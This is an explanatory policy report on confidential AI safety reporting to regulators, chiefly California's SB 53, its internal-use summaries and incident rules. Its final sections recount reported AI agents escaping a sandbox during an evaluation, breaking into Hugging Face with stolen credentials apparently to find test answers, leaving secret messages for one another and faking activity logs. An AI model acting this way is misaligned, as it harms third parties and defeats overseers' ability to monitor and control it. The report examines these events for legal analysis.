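# Confidential safety reports from frontier AI developers to regulators

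## Why governments ask for private safety reports

Confidential safety reports describe the severe risks of the most capable AI models. Developers send them to a public authority, and the public does not see them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all legislated for them in different ways. California's law provides for periodic summaries of risk from internal use, the European Union's for Model Reports and incident reports, New York's for a supervising office, and Illinois's for audits. Most of these laws are very new. New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, when California's first public summary of incidents is also due.

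The reports exist because developers know far more about their models than governments do. A company knows what a model did in safety tests, which employees can use it, and whether some of them use a version with the safeguards switched off. Officials mostly know what the company has chosen to publish, usually when it releases a product. By then the company may have been using the model internally for some time. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. For GPT-5 the period was at least three weeks, which is how long one outside evaluator had access. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. All of these dates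 come from documents the companies published afterwards.

Those weeks matter because a model inside a company often has more access than a released one. Delaney and colleagues point to its access to training infrastructure, safety tests, proprietary code and its own weights (the numerical parameters that make it work, which a thief would want to copy). They expect the gap to grow, because a company whose model speeds up AI research has a reason to keep it from competitors and might release it late or never. Some models are already largely withheld from the public. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general commercial release.

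Regulators in other industries can learn about new technology without waiting for a product launch. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, observe that aviation authorities can inspect new aircraft technology and that financial regulators have privileged access to new products. They argue that the lack of comparable access in AI has left lawmakers unprepared, citing early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models.

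### Who must report, and about which dangers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines the terms that the US state laws share. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. It becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10^26 computing operations (roughly, individual additions and multiplications), including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A **frontier developer** is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A **large frontier developer** is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

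A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to reach 10^26. Real clusters take longer because they run below their theoretical speed. The figure measures the computing that went into a model, and legislators use it as an imperfect stand-in for what the model can do. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss models as capable as those it once covered. They still regard thresholds as necessary, and advise lawmakers to plan for changing them. SB 53 partly provides for this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

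The revenue threshold measures whether a company can bear the burden of compliance and has little to do with danger. An earlier version of the bill set it at $100 million, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the increase among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. As a result, a well-funded laboratory with a very large model and nothing to sell must report serious incidents because it is a frontier developer, but it does not have to give the state periodic reports on internal use, even though its model is used only internally.

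**Catastrophic risk** has a narrow meaning in these laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
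- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harms to which the model did not materially contribute. It also does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage. Under the single-incident rule, a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each would fall below the threshold, even though they would cost $2 billion in total.

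**Internal use** means a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released. SB 53 uses the term without defining it and defines only "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party. Delaney and colleagues interpret internal use as covering both unreleased models and released models that staff run with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. A company that counted only unreleased models would have much less to report.

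A **safety framework** is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. Large frontier developers in California must publish and follow a framework that covers internal use. However, the summary of what a developer found when it assessed its own internal use is confidential.

### What prompts a report

Some reports are due at regular intervals. California's default for internal-use summaries is every three months, although a company may set another reasonable schedule. With a fixed schedule, the authority receives a report even when nothing has gone wrong, and it can easily notice when one is missing. But a company may start using a new model between reports. Anthropic had Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, a period that could fall entirely between two quarterly reports. This is presumably why Delaney and colleagues want a new report whenever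 a company puts a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use.

Their proposal amounts to reporting by event, which existing laws use for incidents and releases. California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The EU's Model Report accompanies a model's release. Event-based reports are timely, but they depend on the developer to recognise that an event has happened and meets the legal definition. A report tied to release also comes too late for anyone to learn from it while the model is still internal.

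The last trigger is a request from the regulator. It is the most flexible of the three because officials can ask about whatever puzzles them, but they must already know enough to ask. A 2024 US federal proposal addressed this problem by following a brief quarterly notice with detailed questions.

### The case for secrecy, and its price

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for keeping the reports private. A useful account of a model's risks may reveal how the company trained it, how much computing it used and what it plans to build next. To address this, Kolt and colleagues propose sending different information to different readers. Details of development and deployment would go only to government. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports.

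Security is a stronger reason, because publication could cause the harm that the report is meant to prevent. Delaney and colleagues recommend a confidential annex for a company's defences against its own staff, since describing those defences publicly would help a malicious employee get round them. They consider reporting on misbehaviour by the models more suitable for a public summary. The California Legislature also gave security as its reason for confidentiality. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify any limit on public access to official records, and SB 53's formal finding is that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The finding does not mention trade secrets, although the act requires officials to consider them before sharing incident reports with other parts of government.

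Governments also ask for private reports because companies may be more candid in them. A company that expects competitors, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers to read a document will write it with those readers in mind. Kolt and colleagues list reputational damage and exposure to lawsuits among developers' reasons for reluctance. They also raise a more troubling possibility, that a duty to disclose test results could discourage some companies from testing rigorously at all. Confidentiality removes only part of this pressure, because the state still reads the report, and in California the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability arising from their reports. Their argument draws on practice in aviation, healthcare and finance, and it is unclear whether AI developers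 would in fact write more frankly in private.

Confidential reports don't get outside scrutiny. When a company publishes a safety assessment, academics can check the method and rivals can point out what is missing. The office that receives a confidential report has to do this work alone, and nobody else can catch the errors it lacks the expertise to spot. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers may misreport, by accident or on purpose. They say that such an office needs secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the legal authority and resources to act.

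The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Confidentiality makes media reports less useful for enforcement, since journalists cannot compare a company's conduct with a filing they cannot read. Bommasani and colleagues note, as a warning, that tobacco companies suppressed independent research and oil companies misrepresented their own internal research on climate change. They do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but they conclude that governments should draw on industry's expertise and have someone else check its claims.

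These arguments justify keeping parts of a report secret better than they justify keeping all of it secret. A diagram of a company's access controls would help an attacker, but a statement that the company assessed a certain risk and judged its safeguards adequate is less clearly dangerous.

### From a federal order to state laws

The United States first required such reports at the federal level through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies developing powerful "dual-use" foundation models report to the government on an ongoing basis. Companies had to describe their training activities, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The threshold was 10^26 operations, which California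 later adopted, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified.

Kolt and colleagues published their proposal that April, while this was under way. The group included Google DeepMind staff as well as academics and policy researchers, so the proposal partly reflects what people inside a developer thought workable. They described both a voluntary scheme and a legal one, and pointed out that the order required "information, reports, or records" without specifying what these should contain.

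The bureau's proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, added much of the procedural detail. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run above the threshold, or any large computing cluster, that it had under way or planned within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would then have 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

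The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries that matter to national defence. This shaped the rule's rationale, which was that the government needed to know about a model's safety partly because the armed forces and their suppliers might come to depend on it. The law also kept the answers confidential unless the president found that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence.

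President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (DLA Piper, *Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology*, 2025). The department appears never to have finalised the reporting rule or formally withdrawn it. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports but left in place the statute that had authorised them.

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. He then asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do, and their working group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The report, by Bommasani and colleagues, took no position on any particular bill. It described an "evidence dilemma"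 in which a government that acts early may choose useless measures, while one that waits for proof may act too late. It proposed policies that generate evidence, under the motto "trust but verify", and recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection, third-party assessment, and a system for reporting harmful events after a model's release.

Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. It adopted much of the report's advice, but legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a follow-up to the California report, that the approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims, but Americans for Responsible Innovation sees no systematic way for them to do so. The text of SB 53 gives more support to the second view, at least for internal use, because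 companies must send summaries of their assessments but the act does not expressly entitle the receiving office to inspect the assessments themselves.

The federal government has since opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, but New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws. The table compares these state laws with the EU's rules and the lapsed federal scheme.

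| Regime | Who receives the reports | What prompts them |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Calendar; critical safety incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The state's supervising office | Calendar; critical safety incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | State authorities | Critical safety incidents |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office of the European Commission | Release of a model; serious incidents |
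| US federal, Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security | Regulator's request; calendar (proposed only) |

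## California's periodic summaries of risk from internal use

California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to periodically send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's emergency-management agency, "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The requirement is a single sentence, section 22757.12(d), and almost every phrase in it leaves the company some choice.

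### What the sentence requires

A company has to send only a summary and can keep the assessment itself. The act does not define "summary" or set a length. It is more specific about other documents. A large developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework, and an incident report must include four items. The act does not list any required items for the internal-use summary, so a company could send its conclusions without the test results behind them, and it would not have to tell OES whether anyone outside the company had checked them.

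A company can leave a finding out of a private summary without marking the omission. The redaction rules, which require a company to explain what kind of material it has removed and to keep the full version for five years, apply only to documents it publishes. However, the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a summary that left out the one alarming result might well be misleading.

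The phrase "any assessment" appears to cover every assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, including informal ones, whereas the transparency report need only summarise assessments made under the safety framework. But "any" can also mean "if there are any". A company that assessed nothing in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to send, and the act does not require it to report that it made no assessment. This weakens one advantage of a fixed schedule, because an official who receives nothing cannot tell whether the company made no assessment or ignored the law.

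The act also doesn't explain what counts as an assessment. A formal risk report to the company's directors surely does, but an engineer's memo about a model behaving oddly is harder to classify. An assessment that found little risk probably counts, because the provision that sets up the filing system refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk". A company might still argue that it doesn't, because the legal definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only risks that are foreseeable and material.

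**Internal use** is also undefined. It is unclear whether the term includes released models, and whether testing a model counts as using it. Under the act, a company does not "deploy" a model by giving it to an outside party mainly for development or evaluation, but that does not necessarily make such testing internal use. The answer matters because companies sometimes run tests with safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026.

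The duty covers only the company's own models above the computing threshold. Delaney and colleagues point out that a model above the threshold is covered even if it is no more dangerous than products already on sale, and they advise companies to file at least a brief report on it. A model below the threshold is not covered, however widely staff use it. At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Kyla Guru, a cyber-threats policy manager at Anthropic, discussed whether the threshold should be lower. She said that a non-frontier model had been involved in the company's own recent security incidents, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

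The schedule is the part that the company controls most openly. Summaries are due every three months by default, but the act sets no date for the first one and does not require companies to follow calendar quarters. A company may instead choose another reasonable schedule and tell OES in writing. OES does not have to approve the choice, and the act does not define "reasonable". A company could propose annual summaries, pointing out that the act requires only an annual review of the safety framework. A court would have to decide whether a yearly summary is reasonable for models that may change every few weeks, and only the Attorney General could bring the case.

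The sentence ends with "written updates, as appropriate", which could mean updates to the schedule or to the summaries. If it means the summaries, a company that started using a much more capable model internally might have to tell OES before the next regular filing. But the company would still decide whether an update was appropriate.

### Who can see the summaries

Companies file through a secure online portal that belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of OES that coordinates the state's cyber defence. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that leads to the portal, lists two kinds of submission, critical safety incidents and the periodic summaries. It reproduces section 22757.12(d) and links to the bill, but has no template or guidance on contents.

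Jonathan Snow, who runs the Homeland Security Division at OES, told the August hearing that the summaries would help the center identify "risk patterns which threat actors may seek to exploit". That use is natural for a cyber-defence team but rather narrow, since the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, which can happen without an outside attacker. Snow made a similar point in the same testimony when he told legislators that nobody had directed the AI intrusions of the preceding weeks.

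The Legislature gave the two kinds of submission quite different treatment.

| | Critical safety incident reports | Internal-use summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Required contents | Date; why the incident qualifies; short description; whether internal use was involved | None listed |
| Duty on OES to review them | Yes | None stated |
| Access only for staff with a specific need to know | Not stated | Yes |
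| Exempt from the Public Records Act | Yes | Yes |
| Express power to send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies | Yes | None stated |
| Annual report drawn from them | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | None required |

The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request documents from state agencies, so a journalist who asks OES for one has no right to receive it. Access is also restricted inside government. OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to those with a need to know and to protect the summaries from unauthorised access.

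Whether OES may pass a summary to another public body is less certain. The act permits OES and the Attorney General to forward incident reports and whistleblower reports, but does not mention internal-use summaries. The omission looks deliberate, because the Public Records Act exemption later in the same section covers all three kinds of document. On that reading, OES should keep the summaries to itself. But the act does not ban sharing them outright, and the "personnel" who may see them are not expressly limited to OES's own staff. A lawyer in the Attorney General's office investigating an inadequate summary would have a good claim to need it, and a stronger one than a legislative committee curious about unreleased models.

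The Department of Technology reviews the act's definitions every year. The summaries could contain some of the best evidence available for that review, but the act does not give the department a way to obtain them.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise state laws that restrict this kind of sharing. They argue that assessments of internal use are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and that states often lack the expertise and resources to act on it. For example, a report on surprising progress in automated AI research would be more useful to federal officials than to a state agency with limited authority. Their example is an Illinois agency, but the objection also applies to California if OES cannot forward its summaries. Security concerns justify handling the summaries carefully, but they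 are a poor reason to exclude federal security officials, since the act already allows OES to send them incident reports, which can be just as sensitive.

An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public. By September 2025, legislators had replaced this public disclosure with confidential summaries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. As a result, OES does not have to publish anything drawn from the summaries, even a count of those received, and its annual report need only cover incidents. Nothing in the act seems to prevent OES from publishing a count, which would reveal very little about any one company.

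### The incentive to assess less

The duty's main weakness is that it depends on assessments whose quality the act does not control. The committee's analysis acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures. Delaney and colleagues likewise find no minimum standard for the plans that companies must write and follow. Arnold and Llerena explain that if companies have to report only when they carry out a risk assessment, and no rule sets how thorough it must be, they have a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous.

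Suppose two companies use equally capable unreleased models. One tests whether its model will sabotage code, asks staff to try to get round the access controls, and finds problems in both areas. The other holds an hour-long meeting and concludes that its existing safeguards are adequate. Both comply with section 22757.12(d) by sending the state a summary, but the first must describe the problems it found, while the second reports only that its safeguards are adequate. An official who compared the two summaries might conclude that the more careful company was the more dangerous.

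The ban on misleading statements adds a little to the problem, because a detailed summary contains more claims that could turn out to be wrong, so a cautious lawyer may prefer a short one. But the act protects statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which should remove most of this worry for an honest company.

It is hard to know how much the incentive affects behaviour. Writing a summary takes little work compared with running the tests, and confidentiality spares the company public embarrassment. Companies also have their own reasons to find out whether a model is safe to run near their code and weights. Anthropic, for example, has published risk reports containing many of the assessments that Delaney and colleagues recommend. Arnold and Llerena do not identify a company that has tested less because of SB 53, but outsiders would find such a case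 hard to detect.

The incentive probably matters most when staff notice something strange and have to decide whether to investigate it formally. According to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity by its agents in May 2026, well before Hugging Face disclosed the breach in July. If OpenAI had assessed that activity as a possible catastrophic risk, and its models were covered, its next summary would have had to include the assessment, but there would have been nothing to summarise if its staff treated the activity as an engineering fault. Arnold and Llerena hope that internal-use reports will reveal this kind of information, such as deceptive behaviour that falls short of a reportable incident, but the present wording largely lets the company decide whether to report it.

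Defenders of the act can reply that companies have less freedom than this suggests, because their safety frameworks must cover internal use. A large frontier developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" internally. Since the framework is binding, a company that promised sabotage tests before extensive internal use would break the law by skipping them.

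This is a good answer to the worry that companies will stop assessing altogether. It does less to prevent superficial assessments, because a company must describe its approach but need not adopt a demanding one. A company could promise "a proportionate review" before extensive internal use in its framework and let staff decide what counts as proportionate and extensive. The hour-long meeting would then satisfy both the framework and the reporting duty. A company that made detailed promises would also have more ways to break them, so it would be tempted to promise less when drafting the framework.

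At that stage, however, the public can see what the company is doing. Companies publish their frameworks on their websites, where researchers can compare them, and a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days, so the public could see if it deleted a promised test. Outsiders cannot see whether the company carried out the tests that remain. OES is better placed to check, because it can read the confidential summary alongside the published framework and ask why a promised test is missing. But the act does not require OES to make that comparison or the company to answer.

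### How a model can fall between two filings

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. Whether a filing date falls within such a period depends on when the period starts. Anthropic's filing schedule does not appear to be public, so the example below assumes that a company files on the last day of each calendar quarter. The right-hand column moves the same 42-day period to start on 1 April.

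| Hypothetical quarter-end schedule | Actual Mythos Preview dates | Same period, starting 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use begins | 24 February | 1 April |
| Company announces the model | 7 April | 13 May |
| First filing after internal use begins | 31 March | 30 June |
| Days of internal use or availability before that filing | 35 | 90 |
| Filing compared with announcement | 7 days before | 48 days after |

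Given the actual dates, Anthropic could have told OES about Mythos Preview in a filing on 31 March, a week before the public heard of it. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a 24-hour review before internal use began, which included checks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests of its dangerous capabilities. A summary could have covered that review and any further assessments completed in the following five weeks. It might have covered less, because companies need time to write and approve a document. If Anthropic had stopped collecting material on 17 March, the summary would have covered only the first three weeks of use.

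With the later start, the whole internal period would have fallen between the filings of 31 March and 30 June. OES could have learned about the model from the newspapers in May and received the summary almost seven weeks later. The company's June filing would still have had to summarise any assessment it made in April, but officials would have lost the chance to ask questions before the model was known outside the company.

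This would not require unusual timing. On the same hypothetical schedule, a 42-day internal period would end before the next filing if it began on any of the first 48 days of a 91-day quarter, slightly more than half. A 21-day period, close to the minimum known for GPT-5, would end before the next filing if it began on any of the first 69 days. A six-month period like GPT-4's would always include at least one filing date. Quarterly summaries therefore work best for models that companies use only internally for a long time, including any they never release.

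The result depends heavily on the schedule. A 42-day period could never fall entirely between two monthly filings, but it would fall between two annual filings for nearly nine out of ten starting dates. A company that chooses its own "reasonable" schedule therefore also decides how often the state learns about a model before its announcement. The company could also close much of the gap voluntarily by sending written updates, which the act allows.

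Quarterly filings are still useful even when they arrive too late for a particular launch. Delaney and colleagues treat them as a backstop for catching gradual change. A company may give an internal model a new tool one week and wider permissions the next, without any single step seeming important enough to report. A regular summary gives someone a reason to look at the combined effect.

### Who has filed

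There is very little public evidence about compliance. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so a company that followed the default schedule from that date would have sent three summaries by the end of September and would owe a fourth at the end of December. Neither OES nor any developer appears to have published how many summaries were filed, which companies filed them or what schedules those companies chose. The need-to-know rule binds OES but leaves companies free to announce that they have filed, so it does not explain the developers' silence.

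In February Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it was too soon to judge the law after a month in force, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She later asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports.

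Snow did not give a number. He replied that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. In his prepared remarks, he had said that OES "can receive" quarterly summaries, which confirmed that the channel existed but not that anyone had used it. He also said that the cybersecurity center had briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations after the summer's incidents and that more meetings would follow. Those briefings suggest that OES regards at least some of the companies as covered, and that officials thought the companies needed reminding of their obligations seven months after the law took effect.

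Part of the confusion comes from the word "threshold". Bauer-Kahan said it was no secret that no company had met the thresholds in SB 53 when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. Later in the hearing, she listed a computing threshold and a spending threshold together with the thresholds of 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage. Computing and revenue determine whether a company is a large frontier developer, while the casualty and damage figures determine whether a risk is catastrophic.

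Whether a developer must file the periodic summaries depends only on its computing and revenue. If Bauer-Kahan meant that no model had exceeded 10^26 operations by September 2025, there might have been no large frontier developers at that time, unless a company was already training such a model. If she meant the incident thresholds, her remark does not apply to the summaries. Snow's answer does not apply to them either, because OpenAI could have to send the state a summary every three months even if the Hugging Face breach was not a reportable incident.

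Outsiders cannot easily tell which models are covered, because the transparency report that accompanies a new model does not have to state how much computing power was used to train it. The Legislature seems to have anticipated this difficulty, since it told the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection held its *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* on 27 October. The next day Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reported that lawmakers had questioned AI executives and experts at a committee hearing. In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues still listed which companies the policy should cover among the choices facing California as it implements the law. Michael Chen, a member of their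 writing group, has since joined OES, which will need staff who can recognize a superficial assessment.

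## California's incident reports and the Hugging Face breach

SB 53's other confidential report follows an event instead of a schedule, and every frontier developer owes it, whatever its revenue. The California Legislature defined four kinds of **critical safety incident** that a developer must report to OES:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
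- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require harm that has already happened. For stolen weights and loss of control, one minor injury is enough. But if thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell the state. The act's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that damages property. The Legislature did not explain why the reporting duty is narrower.

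### Deadlines, contents and readers

A developer must report an incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency. It is unclear whether the developer must then also report to OES. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean that the urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary one, although a cautious company would make both.

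The 24-hour rule is narrower than it seems because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a model escapes its developer's control and begins interfering with a hospital's equipment, SB 53 requires a warning before a patient is harmed only if the model has also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

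The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and any link to internal use. It need not cover which model was involved, what damage the incident caused or how the company stopped it. OES seems free to add questions, but the act does not clearly require developers to answer them. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Developers may also be less likely to report borderline cases, because they must explain why an incident qualifies even when they are unsure that it does.

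Members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A company that a model has attacked could therefore probably file its own report, which would help when the developer does not know what its model has done. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review those from the public.

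OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to other parts of state and federal government, but they must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The act does not mention sharing reports with other developers, foreign governments or companies with the same weakness in their software. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies, and suggest sharing selected information with allies, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

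From 1 January 2027, OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because few companies train models this large. A report describing a single incident with an unreleased model could identify the developer to anyone who had followed the news. The first report may also contain very little, because OES has to cover only incidents that meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and its officials have said that the best-known AI incident of 2026 did not meet it.

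### The breach in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and it had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The models were running as agents, able to carry out long series of actions on their own. OpenAI had confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. They got out and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local.

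Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's first alert to 19 July and its discovery of the link to 20 July. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026). A research model that OpenAI had built for internal use only was mainly responsible. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but no physical injuries were reported.

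### Was the breach reportable?

The breach fits none of the three categories that require harm. It injured no one, so it cannot fall under the provisions on stolen weights or loss of control, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents for a time. It resembles a catastrophic risk, since the definition includes both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of a developer's control, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

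The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion are part of what makes a risk catastrophic, and it is hard to see how a risk of mass harm has materialised when no mass harm has occurred. A lawyer might argue, less convincingly, that a catastrophic risk can materialise in part, so that any harm from an autonomous cyberattack would count, since the wording of the second category is only "harm", with no figure attached.

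The remaining category is deception of the developer, which requires no minimum level of harm. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that each element of this category was open to argument and that the breach might well not satisfy all of them.

Deception counts under the statute only if a model deceives its own developer, and at the time it seemed doubtful that the agents had done so. An agent can get past security controls without deceiving anyone, and Arnold and Llerena noted that these agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task. Public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) reported that they used stolen credentials at Hugging Face. Using someone else's credentials is a form of pretence, but it deceived Hugging Face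 rather than the agents' developer, so it does not settle the question.

Stronger evidence came on 26 August, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published the results of an outside investigation with Redwood Research. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Developers rely on logs to monitor their models, so a model that falsifies them comes close to the central case the Legislature described. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to pass a test and misled its monitors only incidentally. The statute does require deception "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which suggests that the deception must have that purpose. But a model that deceives its developer will usually have some further goal, and the category would cover almost nothing if having such a goal excused the deception.

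The law's exception for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get round its controls. For example, a test that tempted a model to falsify its logs would be exempt. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had contemplated an attack on a real company. Some news coverage has described the exception too broadly. KQED wrote in July that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes the reporting rules as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

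OpenAI's best argument on this point is that models in a hacking test are invited to defeat security controls, and that it had removed safeguards to see what the models could do. But the sandbox was there to contain the test and was not a target. OpenAI also says the first unauthorised communication between agents, and their first unauthorised access to the internet, happened during training in May, which the exception for evaluations would not protect.

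The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. They consider a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries far short of the mass harm described in the statute.

The opposing argument is that the statute requires evidence of risk in this category, and that three other categories already cover harm. In July the agents escaped their developer's control and carried out an attack that no human had directed. The Legislature had named both as routes to catastrophe. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

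The act does not specify the baseline for judging whether the risk increased. If the baseline is what the developer believed before the incident, almost any serious escape that surprised the company would qualify. If it is the risk from other models of similar ability, the breach might show only that OpenAI's sandbox was weak. The evidence published in August supports a respectable argument that the breach was reportable, but a court could reasonably find that it does not show the required increase in risk.

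Arnold and Llerena object more generally that SB 53's definition gives a company no duty to report until it knows whether an event involved deception, or what it revealed about risk. A company often cannot tell until somebody has investigated, and reports are supposed to prompt that investigation.

### The state's position

Mission Local later asked OES about Jonathan Snow's 10 August statement that the breach "did not meet the threshold". An OES spokesperson replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither Snow nor the spokesperson said in these statements which requirement the breach failed to meet.

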